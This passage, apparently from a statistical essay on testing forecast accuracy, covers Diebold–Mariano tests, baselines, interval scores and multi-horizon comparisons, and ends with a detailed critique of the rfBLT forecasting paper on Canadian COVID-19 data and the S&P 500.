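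Bartlett weights shrink the covariances steadily more as the lag grows, which guarantees a positive estimate but makes it too small. In the earlier example, they would give a V of about 471 instead of 700. Coroneo and Iacone's periodogram method splits the loss differential into cycles of different lengths and estimates V from the strength of the m slowest. The estimate is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The analyst sets m to the cube root of the number of windows, rounded down, and uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With 86 windows, m is 4 and the statistic has to exceed 2.31 instead of 1.99.

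Harvey and colleagues recommend the periodogram test for multi-step forecasts. For one-step forecasts, they prefer the ordinary test with the small-sample correction, because its variance estimate can't be negative there and it detects real differences more often. With 16 windows, it detected a real difference in 82% of samples, compared with 66% for the periodogram test.

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026), which compares ARIMA with several machine-learning models for forecasting Canadian inflation, probably ran into this problem. At twelve months there were 45 forecasts, only four of which do not overlap. The test of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, against ARIMA returned "not a number". Agyekum attributes this to a near-zero variance in the loss differential. That is hard to believe, because ARIMA's root-mean-square error was 3.32 and XGBoost's was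 0.94, and a gap that large would have to stay almost the same every month. A negative estimate of V is a more likely cause, because its square root is undefined.

The paper's three-month results also contradict each other. ARIMA had a lower root-mean-square error than XGBoost (1.09 against 1.16), but the Diebold–Mariano table lists XGBoost as significantly more accurate. Both comparisons use squared error, so they must favor the same model if they cover the same windows. Readers can check other papers for the same contradiction.

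### Weak, nested and identical baselines

A poor baseline can make a real gain harder to detect. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2025) compared a simple autoregression for euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. When inflation stays above 2% for years, the constant forecast is too low throughout, so the loss differential is strongly autocorrelated far beyond lag h − 1. The autoregression was not significantly better, even at short horizons where it was more accurate.

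If the loss differential follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9, its long-run variance is 19 times its ordinary variance, and 86 windows carry about as much information as four or five independent ones. Coroneo and Iacone show that the test loses power as this dependence grows. When the dependence is strong enough, the test has no power and often rejects equal accuracy when it is true. They suggest checking the loss differential for a unit root before relying on the test. A plot of d(t) also helps, since a few long swings are easy to see.

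A baseline that fails in nearly the same way every time has the opposite effect, because the test statistic grows when the loss differential hardly varies. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) compares a repaired model with one whose percentage error is almost always between 96 and 100%, and the statistics reach 251 for one-step forecasts and 199 for recursive ones. The paper treats them as a check on effect size, but they also depend on how steady the gain is. Its other test, based on ranks across forecast origins, cannot give a one-sided p-value below 2⁻ⁿ with n origins. With four origins the limit is 0.0625, so even a gain at every origin can't be significant at the 5% level.

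Comparison is also harder when the model contains the baseline as a special case, as an autoregression for price changes contains the naive forecast. If price changes are unpredictable, the larger model still estimates coefficients whose true values are zero, and the noise in those estimates adds to its error. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, show that the larger model's mean squared error on the test data should then be higher than the naive forecast's. Their test adjusts for this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's mean squared error.

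A significant result from the adjusted test means that the larger model captures some predictability, but its forecasts may still be less accurate than the baseline's. A user choosing between the forecasts therefore needs the unadjusted comparison. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that there are simpler and more convincing full-sample methods for comparing models.

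In the extreme case, the two forecasts are identical. If an automatic search selects ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant at every origin, the loss differential against the naive forecast is always zero, so the test statistic is zero divided by zero. For models that may coincide, *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator.

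A model that doesn't beat the baseline may still be useful when combined with it. In the running example, the average of forecasts A and B is 101, 102, 103 and 104. Its misses add up to 5, less than the total for either forecast alone. An encompassing test checks whether giving the second forecast some weight reduces the squared error. It works like the Diebold–Mariano test, but with d(t) = e₁(e₁ − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the two forecasts' errors.

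### Interval scores depend on a few misses

When an actual value falls inside two competing intervals, the difference in their interval scores is the difference in their widths. Only misses show whether the narrower interval is too narrow. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, concludes that the effective sample size is the number of misses, not the number of windows. A test of 99% intervals on 10,000 forecasts depends on little more than a hundred misses.

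When few observations fall outside the intervals, the Diebold–Mariano test favours the narrower intervals, whether or not they are better. Suppose one forecaster issues correct 99% intervals of constant width, and another issues narrower constant-width intervals that cover only 98%. The narrower intervals have an 18% chance of containing every observation in 86 independent windows. If that happens, the loss differential is the same in every window, so its variance is zero and the test favours the worse forecaster with apparent certainty.

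Coelho found signs of this in forecasts of extreme losses for seven stock indices. Each test period lasted 250 days and should contain about six exceedances at the 97.5% level. In these periods, 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious model. The usual small-sample corrections do not solve the problem, but a bootstrap-t test largely does, because it estimates the distribution of the whole statistic, including its standard error, from resampled data instead of assuming a normal distribution.

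### Comparing forecasts at several steps

A seven-step forecast gives seven Diebold–Mariano statistics. If the steps were independent and the two forecasts equally accurate, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the seven is significant at the 5% level. Correlation between the steps lowers that chance but does not bring it down to 5%.

*Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) compares recursive and direct forecasts of production workers' earnings, one of the economic series that Marcellino and colleagues used. Testing each horizon from 2 to 24 months separately gives 23 statistics. Most favour direct forecasts, but only six are significant, and six of the others favour recursion. Sampling error can easily produce such a mixture, since even the true model will sometimes forecast less accurately than a rival at a few horizons.

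Quaedvlieg defines two ways in which one forecast can be better over a whole path:

- Uniform superiority means a lower expected loss at every step.
- Average superiority means a lower weighted average of the expected losses, so a gain at one step can make up for a loss at another.

In the running example, B has a smaller average miss than A but does worse at step 2. If the expected losses followed the same pattern, B would be superior on average but not uniformly. Testing for average superiority requires the analyst to choose a weight for each step. Equal weights are the obvious default, but they let the large losses at late steps dominate the average.

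To test uniform superiority, Quaedvlieg takes the smallest of the h statistics and finds its critical value by bootstrap. *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2023) proves that this critical value is too low because it assumes that the two forecasts are equally accurate at every step. Uniform superiority is also false when the new forecast is much better at six steps and only equal at the seventh, and in that case the test wrongly finds superiority far more often.

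An example with seven independent steps shows the size of the error. If the forecasts are equally accurate at every step, the smallest of the seven statistics exceeds −0.39 in only 5% of samples, so −0.39 becomes the critical value. If the new forecast is instead clearly better at six steps and equal at one, the smallest statistic will almost always come from the equal step, where it exceeds −0.39 in 65% of samples. The test would then wrongly indicate uniform superiority 65% of the time instead of 5%. Real steps are correlated, which reduces the distortion, but Monschang and colleagues still find severe distortions in simulations with correlated steps.

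The correct critical value is the ordinary one, 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which means the new forecast must be significantly better at every step separately. No bootstrap is needed. In large samples, the test never exceeds its stated error rate. It is conservative when the forecasts are equally good at several steps, and it will often fail to rank two forecasts over a long horizon.

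Monschang and colleagues repeated the comparison of direct and recursive forecasts on four of the economic series. For two of them, Quaedvlieg had reported that recursion was uniformly superior at every maximum horizon from 2 to 24 months. With the correct critical value, only the results for a maximum of two months remained significant. For a third series, a bond yield, no evidence in favour of direct forecasts remained. For the fourth, Quaedvlieg had counted negative statistics as evidence for recursion, although a negative value means direct forecasts did better at one or more steps. The 2026 journal article of the same title includes the corrected theory and extends the comparison. The proof does not affect the test of average superiority.

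Both of Quaedvlieg's tests also require a training set of limited length, so they can be used with a sliding window or a model fitted once, but not with an expanding training set.

### Choosing the best of many results

Trying many models has the same effect as testing many steps. With a standard error of 0.12, the best of ten models with no directional skill has an expected MDA of about 69% if their results are independent. A researcher who reported only that model would seem to have found directional skill. Ten models, seven steps, three measures and three series give 630 comparisons with the baseline, and about 32 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

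Dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons prevents this, but with 630 comparisons it would miss almost any real gain. White's reality check (2000) misses fewer because it accounts for the similarity between models. The analyst resamples blocks of windows, using the same blocks for every model, and subtracts each model's actual average gain so that no model has a true advantage. The best remaining gain in each resample shows what luck alone can produce. The p-value is the share of resamples in which that gain is at least as large as the best gain in the real data. Hansen's 2005 version reduces the influence of very bad models, which otherwise make the test too conservative.

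A model confidence set is useful when there is no natural baseline. The procedure starts with all the models, tests whether they are equally accurate, removes the worst if they are not, and repeats until the test no longer finds a difference. The remaining set contains the best model with a stated probability. Quaedvlieg extends this to several horizons. With short test periods, the set often contains most of the models because there is too little evidence to separate them.

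These tests cover only the models the analyst includes. They can't correct for settings the analyst tried and dropped, or for a measure chosen after seeing the results. The best protection is to name one main comparison in advance, with its measure, horizon and baseline, and treat any others as exploratory.

The random seed is another hidden choice. A neural network trained twice on the same data gives different forecasts because training starts from random weights. Suppose a network's error is on average 2% higher than the naive forecast's, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between training runs. The best of 30 runs will typically have an error about 2% lower than the naive forecast's.

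Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, list this among three practices that inflate results for share-index forecasts, along with smoothing the test values before scoring and leaving out the naive forecast. They argue that together these practices can make a forecast that is no better than the naive one appear to cut the error by 30 to 40%. Their own comparison trains each configuration 30 times and reports the average and spread. Another fair option is to average the forecasts from all the runs and test the result as a single model. Thirty runs on 86 windows should not be counted as 2,580 independent observations, because the same shocks affect every run.

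### How far ahead a forecast is informative

For a stationary series, the mean is hard to beat at long horizons because every good forecast eventually approaches it. With an AR(1) coefficient of 0.9, the best possible forecast reduces squared error relative to the mean by 23% at step 7, 8% at step 12 and 0.6% at step 24. Detecting the gain at step 24 would require a very long test period, even with a perfect model.

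Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast*, test whether a forecast's squared error is smaller than the variance of the series. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for comparing a forecast with the mean does not follow a normal distribution here, because most models contain a constant forecast as a special case. They modify the statistic and propose a simpler alternative, which was more reliable in small samples. It involves regressing the actual values on the forecasts and a constant, then checking whether the slope is significantly above zero.

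Testing each step in turn until the result is no longer significant gives an estimate of the longest informative horizon. For non-stationary series, the tests apply to changes instead of levels. A short test period tends to shorten the estimated horizon, since a small but real gain at a late step may not be significant. A forecast that exaggerates movements can pass the regression test and still have a larger error than forecasting the mean, unless the user shrinks those movements.

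Breitung and Knüppel applied the tests to average forecasts from professional forecasters for the G7 countries and the euro area. Forecasts of economic growth were informative only up to two quarters ahead on average, and forecasts of the main economic variables were informative barely beyond two to four quarters. The limit also depends on how the target is defined. In earlier work they cite, forecasts of quarterly growth were informative for about one quarter, while forecasts of year-on-year growth were informative for about four. Part of that difference arises because half of the year covered by a year-on-year forecast has already happened when the forecast is made two quarters ahead.

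### One episode and many windows

Standard errors measure how much a gain varies within the test period, so they can't measure how it varies between episodes if the data contain only one. Suppose a model's gain over ARIMA differs from one epidemic wave to the next, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15%. If the model happens to be 20% better in the wave tested, adding more windows from that wave will make the gain look more significant, but the expected gain in the next wave is still zero. The same applies to a test period that covers a single market crash, however many daily windows it contains.

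The Canadian inflation study's forecasts run from September 2020 to April 2026, a period with one surge in inflation and one return to normal, so XGBoost's 72% lower error at twelve months rests on a single episode. Random Forest, another tree-based method in the study, had a slightly smaller error at twelve months than at one month (1.07 against 1.12). This is unusual and could come from calculating the two errors on different sets of windows or from leaked future data, and a significance test would not detect either problem.

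If the gain changes during the test period, the ordinary test treats the change as noise and loses power. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) avoid this by measuring variation around a local average of the loss differential rather than the overall average. Their test still assesses the average gain over the whole period, which can hide a recent loss. A model that gains 10 per window in the first half and loses 8 in the second has an average gain of 1, but this is of little use to someone who needs forecasts now. Researchers should therefore also report the gain for each year, wave or market phase.

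Average performance can understate the harm done by long spells of poor forecasts. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) argues that such spells are costly both for policymakers and for a model's credibility. It also points out that, when loss differentials are uncorrelated, the Diebold–Mariano statistic equals the square root of the number of windows times a Sharpe ratio, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. A small, steady gain can therefore be more statistically significant than a large, erratic one.

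### Whether the gain is large enough

The most useful figure to report is the percentage gain over the baseline, with its uncertainty. If the baseline's average squared error in the earlier example is 30, the average differential of 3 is a 10% gain. With the covariances and the small-sample correction included, its 95% interval runs from about −10% to 30%. The data are therefore compatible with both a large improvement and a noticeable loss, and a report that says only "not significant" omits this range. A gain of this size would need about 300 windows to reach significance. The report should also state whether the gain is in squared error or root-mean-square error, since a 10% reduction in the first is only about a 5% reduction in the second.

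With thousands of windows, even a gain of 0.5% can be highly statistically significant. Whether a gain that small matters depends on the decision the forecast informs. The Diebold–Mariano test accepts any loss function, so an analyst who knows what forecast errors cost can test the difference in cost directly.

Suppose the running example shows demand for hospital beds, and a missing bed costs 5 while an empty one costs 1. Forecast A, the naive forecast, is too low at every step, by 13 beds in total, and costs 65. Forecast B is never too low, and its 7 empty beds cost 7. If these costs were reversed, A would cost 13 and B 35, so A would be the better choice despite its larger error.

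## A published comparison examined: COVID-19 cases, COVID-19 deaths and the S&P 500

In *rfBLT*, published in November 2025, Nguyen and Ho forecast three real series seven days ahead with a new recursive model, rfBLT, and five competitors. The competitors were ARIMA, Holt's method, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) and rfBL, a simpler variant of their own model. They report relative error and MDA for all six models, and the coverage and width of 95% intervals for the four that produce them.

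The paper's abstract describes rfBLT as comparable to traditional methods on simulated data and "significantly outperforming" both conventional and machine-learning models on real data. The abstract of Nguyen's (2026) master's thesis, *Random Feature Bayesian Lasso Takens Model for Time Series Forecasting*, repeats the claim, but the published results support a much narrower one.

### A model that extends the recent trend

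The name stands for Random Feature Bayesian Lasso Takens. Takens' theorem concerns deterministic systems in which the forecaster can observe only one variable. If the system has d variables, 2d + 1 or more past values of the observed one can stand in for all the others. Nguyen and Ho use nine past values for the epidemic data, the theorem's minimum for four variables, and 20 for the S&P 500, about a month of trading.

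The model works in four steps:

1. Compute the change in the series from each day to the next, and average the changes over seven days.
2. Pass the last nine (or 20) values through a large set of cosine functions with random weights, which stay fixed. There are about half as many functions as training points.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the averaged change from the cosines. The Bayesian lasso pulls weak coefficients towards zero and produces many plausible sets of coefficients instead of one.
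4. For each set, add the predicted change and some random noise to the last value, feed the result back in, and continue for seven days. The mean of these paths is the forecast, and their outer quantiles are the interval limits.

Each simulated path feeds its noise back into later steps and uses the same coefficients throughout, as it should. The intervals are therefore prediction intervals, although Nguyen and Ho call them credible intervals.

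Nguyen and Ho point out that the averaging in step 1 makes the model slower to notice sudden changes. It also builds in a tendency to extend the latest trend, because the averaged change is

[y(t+1) − y(t−6)] / 7 = [y(t) − y(t−6)] / 7 + [y(t+1) − y(t)] / 7

The model's inputs already contain the first term on the right, so only the second depends on the future. Suppose an index has risen by 60 points in six days and tomorrow's change is unpredictable, with an average of zero. The best forecast is no change, but a model trained on this target will learn to forecast a rise of 60/7, or about 8.6 points. This adds error on a random walk, but it does little harm and may help in an epidemic, where growth usually continues for weeks.

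It also explains how quickly rfBLT reacts to a turn. When a steady rise is followed by an equally steep fall, the six-day change becomes negative on the fourth day of the fall. In the published forecasts, rfBLT turned down about three days after deaths peaked and about five days after cases peaked, and it turned up about four days after a trough in the S&P 500.

### 303 windows and three big turns

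Both COVID-19 series cover Canada's second wave and start on 13 August 2020. The training set starts at 100 days and grows by a day at each origin. The case series ends on day 207, in early March 2021, and the death series on day 222. The S&P 500 series has 845 trading days from January 2022 to May 2025. The first training set uses 753 of them, so the test begins in mid-January 2025. With a seven-day horizon, there are 101 windows for cases, 116 for deaths and 86 for the S&P 500.

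Only 15, 17 and 13 of those windows fit into the test periods without overlapping. There are even fewer large events. The case series has one main peak (day 151), the death series has one main peak (day 167), and the S&P 500 has one sharp drop (day 809). A method that happens to forecast one of these events well can score better in several neighbouring windows at once.

The test was also retrospective. Nguyen and Ho took the COVID-19 data from a government website in 2022, when the counts for late 2020 may have been more complete than they were during the wave. A forecaster working then could have done worse with any of the six methods.

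### Simulated epidemics

Before turning to real data, Nguyen and Ho simulated an epidemic in a population of a million. In their model, people move from susceptible to exposed, infected and removed, and some infections go undetected. They added noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the peak, took a seven-day average, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the median relative error of forecasts from five origins.

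| Origin | rfBLT | ARIMA | Holt | rfBL | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 85, rising | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Day 102, near the peak | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Day 108, at the peak | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Day 114, starting to fall | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Day 125, falling | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

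No method is best in every phase. rfBLT is clearly best while infections are climbing, the LSTM just before the peak, rfBL at the peak, and ARIMA and Holt just after it. By day 125, rfBLT, ARIMA and Holt perform about equally well. rfBLT's error is half of ARIMA's at day 85 but more than a third higher at day 114, so testing only one of those days would give a misleading comparison.

Coverage also depends on the phase. From day 85, ARIMA's and Holt's 95% intervals contained about 80% of the values on the first forecast day but only 20% on the seventh, while rfBLT's contained roughly 85%. From day 114 the order reversed, and by the seventh day rfBLT's coverage had dropped to 55% while ARIMA's and Holt's was still 85%.

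The 100 simulations share one underlying curve and differ only in their noise. Their results are fairly precise for that curve on those five days, but they provide no more evidence about epidemics in general than a single epidemic would.

Real forecasts show the same dependence on phase. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Accuracy was generally worst when reported cases were changing quickly. In the growth phases of three waves, including the winter wave of 2020, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. Nguyen and Ho's coverage tables for the Canadian data average over the whole test period, so they can't show whether rfBLT's intervals maintained their coverage during growth, when a hospital would have needed them most.

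### Canadian cases: rfBLT's best series

On daily new cases, rfBLT had the lowest median relative error of the six methods. ARIMA, Holt and the random forest were somewhat worse, and rfBL and the LSTM were much worse.

rfBLT's intervals also compare well with ARIMA's. On the seventh day, they contained 80 of the 101 actual values (79.2%), while ARIMA's contained 74 (73.3%), and their median width was smaller, at 1,352 cases against 1,476. Higher coverage from narrower intervals means that rfBLT's central forecasts were closer to the outcomes, or at least that its interval widths better matched its errors. If ARIMA's errors were normal, narrowing its intervals to rfBLT's width would have lowered its coverage to about 69%, so rfBLT's advantage at equal width would be about ten percentage points rather than six. On the first two days, ARIMA's intervals were slightly narrower, and rfBLT's coverage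 was equal or higher.

Both methods' coverage is far below 95%, which would be 96 of the 101 windows. If the intervals were correct, the standard error of coverage would be about four percentage points, even allowing for overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain 79%. Low coverage is also common in other forecasts. Of the 22 to 23 sets of national and state forecasts that Lopez and colleagues examined, only one had coverage of at least 90% at every geographic scale.

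The six-window lead over ARIMA is much less certain. rfBLT began to forecast a decline about five days after the January peak and ARIMA somewhat later, so a few consecutive origins after that peak could have produced most of the difference. Readers can't check this because Nguyen and Ho do not publish results for each window in the paper.

Most of the methods also forecast poorly during a trough around day 135, which was Christmas Day. Reduced testing and reporting over the holiday probably contributed to the dip, and no model could have learned that effect from the hundred days before it.

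### How a seven-day average makes direction easier

For cases, the MDA of rfBLT, ARIMA, Holt and the random forest fell from about 0.75 on the first day to 0.65 on the seventh. The 0.5 of a coin toss is a weak baseline for these scores, because the target is a trailing seven-day average and six of the days in tomorrow's average have already happened.

Successive changes in a moving average share most of their daily shocks, so they tend to have the same sign even when the shocks are independent. Statisticians have known of this problem since at least 1960, when Working published *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*. Watkins, in *The Effect of Averaging Variables Which Are the Cumulative Sum*, advises against analysing averages at all and prefers the value at a fixed point in each interval.

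The same reasoning gives the scores available on a seven-day average of a driftless random walk. Over q days, the average changes by a weighted sum of shocks, some from before the origin and some from after it. At step 1, the six known shocks and the one unknown shock have equal weight, so 6/7 of the variance is known in advance. At step 7, the known shocks have weights 1 to 6 and the unknown ones 1 to 7. The known share of the variance is then 91/231, or 39%. If R is that share and the shocks are normal, the best possible forecast has the right sign with probability

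½ + arcsin(√R) / π

| Step | Known share of the variance | Best possible MDA | MDA of repeating the latest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| 4 | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 7 | 39% | 72% | 67% |

Without the averaging, every entry in the last two columns would be 50%. If the daily counts were a random walk, a rule that repeats the latest direction would thus match or beat the published MDAs on cases.

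Daily counts are not quite a random walk, because they also contain reporting noise, which makes the moving average less likely to keep moving the same way. If the counts were only independent noise around a constant level, the simple rule of repeating the latest direction would score 50% at step 1. A forecaster who knows the daily counts could still score 75%, because the count about to drop out of the average helps predict which way the average will move. The trend of the epidemic pushes the scores back up. The only way to find the right benchmark is to run the simple rule on the actual series, which Nguyen and Ho did not do.

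*Systematic assessment of the effects of space averaging and time averaging* (2022), a study of weather forecasts, seems to suggest the opposite. It found that averaging over time improved predictability less than intuition suggests. In an AR(1) model, a two-day average looks much smoother than the original series but stays correlated with its own past for only slightly longer. That result concerns the level, which is already fairly predictable in a persistent series. MDA scores the sign of a short-term change, which the overlap affects a great deal.

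The seven-day average on the seventh forecast day covers the week after the forecast origin, so multiplying it by seven gives that week's total, which is useful to forecast. The averages at earlier steps include days already observed, so good scores on them deserve less weight.

The averaging also reduces how much evidence the windows provide. The average's change over seven days depends on 13 daily shocks instead of seven, so the actual directions are correlated for windows up to 12 days apart.

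### Canadian deaths: ARIMA on error, rfBLT on direction

ARIMA had the lowest median relative error on deaths. rfBLT came close, and its errors varied less from window to window. This consistency could matter more to a user than a small difference in the median, but the paper gives no mean or high percentile to show how much it matters.

ARIMA's intervals were better at long horizons. On the seventh day they contained 94 of the 116 actual values with a median width of 38.1 deaths, while rfBLT's contained 92 with a median width of 48.2, about a quarter wider. Even at one day ahead, each method covered only 95 of the 116 values (82%), so long-range uncertainty cannot explain that shortfall.

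rfBLT did better on direction at the later steps. Its MDA rose from around 0.6 on the first day to nearly 0.8 on the seventh, while ARIMA, Holt and the random forest went from about 0.65 to 0.75. So rfBLT was behind at the start and ahead at the end. A rising MDA is plausible for a noisy series with a strong trend, because day-to-day noise often reverses a one-day change but seldom a seven-day one.

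rfBLT's lead on the seventh day is about five points, or six windows. Deaths peaked on day 167. rfBLT began forecasting a decline about three days later, while ARIMA, Holt and the random forest continued to forecast a rise until around day 180. rfBLT therefore had the right direction in about ten windows where its main competitors did not, which is more than enough to account for its lead. Forecasting a decline soon after a peak is valuable, but this evidence comes from only one peak.

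### The S&P 500: a naive forecast under another name

ARIMA and Holt had the lowest median relative errors on the S&P 500, and the random forest and rfBLT had slightly higher errors. But ARIMA's MDA was only 0.03 to 0.05, the lowest of any model, because its forecasts were flat.

The interval widths show which model the automatic search chose. For a random walk, the intervals should widen in proportion to the square root of the forecast step.

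| Day | ARIMA width | Day-1 width × √day | rfBLT width | ARIMA coverage | rfBLT coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.7 | 191.7 | 181.7 | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 271.1 | 271.1 | 269.2 | 84.9% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 383.4 | 383.4 | 423.6 | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 507.1 | 507.2 | 644.2 | 76.7% | 87.2% |

The match is almost exact. Together with the flat forecasts, it means that in a typical window "ARIMA" was ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant, which is the naive forecast. An MDA of 0.03 to 0.05 corresponds to three or four hits in 86 windows, presumably from the few origins where the search selected a different model. The S&P 500 comparison therefore effectively includes a naive baseline, labelled "ARIMA", and rfBLT had a higher median error than that baseline.

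Holt's interval widths are nearly the same as ARIMA's (192.1 on the first day and 507.7 on the seventh), so its forecasts were also close to the last value plus a small slope. Its MDA was 0.43 to 0.53. The two methods had similar errors and intervals, but their MDAs differ roughly tenfold because ARIMA's forecast line was exactly flat and Holt's was not.

rfBLT had the highest MDA, at around 0.5 to 0.6. Giving flat forecasts half a point would put ARIMA at about 0.5. The LSTM offers another yardstick, because it forecast a fall throughout the test and scored about the same as Holt. If all its forecasts were below the last value, its MDA is simply the share of windows in which the index fell, roughly half. Always predicting a rise would then have scored about 0.5 too. For a driftless random walk, an MDA on 86 overlapping seven-day windows has to exceed about 70% to be significant, and rfBLT's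 is well below that.

In the last two columns of the table, interval width explains nearly all the difference in coverage between rfBLT and ARIMA at both ends of the horizon. On the seventh day, rfBLT's intervals covered the actual value in 75 of 86 windows, compared with 66 for ARIMA, but they were 27% wider. If ARIMA's errors were normal, widening its intervals by 27% would have raised their coverage from 76.7% to 87%, almost exactly rfBLT's figure. At one day ahead, rfBLT's intervals were 5% narrower than ARIMA's. The same calculation gives ARIMA 78% coverage at rfBLT's width, close to the 76.7% that rfBLT achieved.

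Nguyen and Ho interpret the widening as the model accounting for growing uncertainty in a volatile series. A more mechanical explanation is the averaged target. Each simulated shock enters the recent trend, which the model then extends, so the paths spread faster than those of a random walk. If the index really were a random walk and rfBLT had learned its target perfectly, the seventh-day interval would be 4.2 times as wide as the first-day one. rfBLT's published ratio is 3.5, and ARIMA's is 2.6. By the same reasoning, rfBLT's first-day interval should be about 6% narrower than ARIMA's, and it was 5% narrower.

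The extra width was still useful in this test, because the index was more volatile in spring 2025 than ARIMA's intervals allowed for. Even ARIMA's one-day intervals covered only 80% of the actual values. In a calmer period, rfBLT's seventh-day intervals might have been too wide.

### The missing interval score

The paper does not report a proper score, which would show whether the higher coverage justified the wider intervals. The published tables allow a rough estimate of the interval score for the seventh day, assuming that the errors were normal with mean zero and that every interval had the median width.

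| Series | Method | Values covered | Median width | Estimated interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | rfBLT | 80 of 101 | 1,352 | 3,500 |
| Cases | ARIMA | 74 of 101 | 1,476 | 5,100 |
| Deaths | rfBLT | 92 of 116 | 48.2 | 120 |
| Deaths | ARIMA | 94 of 116 | 38.1 | 90 |
| S&P 500 | rfBLT | 75 of 86 | 644 | 1,100 |
| S&P 500 | ARIMA | 66 of 86 | 507 | 1,500 |

Lower scores are better, so on these estimates rfBLT does better than ARIMA on cases and the S&P 500 and worse on deaths. The assumptions are crude, because misses around a peak or a market crash are probably larger than a normal distribution implies, and a few of them could change which method scores better. On the S&P 500, the estimated errors of the two methods are the same size, so rfBLT's better score comes entirely from its wider intervals, and widening ARIMA's intervals would have had the same effect.

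*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which also covers a second wave, is an example of a fuller evaluation. The researchers fixed the study design in advance and reported a weighted interval score (an average over several nominal levels), absolute error and coverage. The weighted score generalises absolute error, so it can be compared with the absolute error of models that give only a single path. Nguyen and Ho could have used this to put the LSTM and the random forest on the same scale as the four interval methods.

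### The missing naive forecast and significance test

The German and Polish study uses a baseline that predicts the same number of cases or deaths as in the past week. For a seven-day average, that is the naive forecast on the seventh day. Nguyen and Ho could have included it with almost no extra work, and its absence matters because it was hard to beat during the pandemic. Only seven of the 22 teams that Lopez and colleagues compared at state level had a better weighted interval score than a baseline centred on the latest week's count. At national level, 11 did. Those forecasts ran up to four weeks ahead, so the naive forecast might perform differently over seven days of a strongly trending wave. But without its score, readers can't tell whether ARIMA, which rfBLT beat on cases, was itself a good forecast.

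ARIMA and Holt satisfy the basic advice of the EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, which call for a benchmark, such as an autoregression, and a reason for choosing it. The guidelines mention the Diebold–Mariano test but do not require it, and larger studies have also omitted it. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports no formal test because its authors were unsure how best to run one across many models. They also warn that the choice of baseline affects the relative scores.

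Nguyen and Ho had an easier task, with one new model and one obvious model to compare it with, and they used the word "significantly". A Diebold–Mariano test of rfBLT against ARIMA on each series would have needed only the loss per window, which their code must already compute. With so few independent windows, the test might well have been inconclusive.

The machine-learning baselines are weak in some respects. Nguyen and Ho took the LSTM's settings from a study that predicted movements, but their LSTM predicts the level of each series. It forecast a fall in the S&P 500 at every stage of the test, which suggests a poor fit more than a limit of the method. Beating it is therefore little evidence about neural networks in general. The random forest, by contrast, predicts relative changes, because Nguyen and Ho found that this lowered its error.

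### Did the scaling use future data?

Nguyen and Ho rescale each real series to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend splitting the data before any such step. Rescaling before the split would be a large mistake for the case series, because its peak on day 151 falls in the test period, 50 days after the first forecasts.

The scaling formula appears to use only data available when each forecast is made. It takes the minimum and maximum over observations 1 to n and converts back forecasts for n + 1 to n + h, so n must be the forecast origin. In the evaluation formulas, however, n is the length of the whole series. If the code used that n for scaling, the early forecasts would have used the later peak. The paper does not resolve the ambiguity, but readers could check the public code.

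Even a mistake in the rescaling would probably have changed the forecasts little. ARIMA and Holt give practically the same forecasts after any such rescaling. rfBLT would receive smaller inputs at the early origins, which would change how sharply its cosines respond to them, but nothing in the model pushes its forecasts toward 1. The seven-day averages use no future data, because each one covers only the current day and the six before it.

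### Was rfBLT "significantly" better?

The paper contains no statistical test, so the claim has no support in the statistical sense of the word. If it just means "much better", it holds against the LSTM and rfBL on the two COVID-19 series, where both had far larger errors than rfBLT. It does not hold against ARIMA, because rfBLT had the lower median error on only one of the three series, and on the S&P 500 it did worse than what was in effect the last closing value. The paper's conclusion makes a weaker claim than its abstract, describing rfBLT's relative errors as comparable to those of the best methods.

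The case series provides the best evidence for rfBLT. On that series, the model had the lowest median error, and from the third day onwards its intervals were narrower than ARIMA's and had higher coverage. Its forecasts also responded more quickly after both COVID-19 peaks, which the model's design explains. Whether this quicker response would help in another wave is an open question, but Nguyen and Ho could test it with their existing data, since their Canadian series contain five waves and they tested only one.
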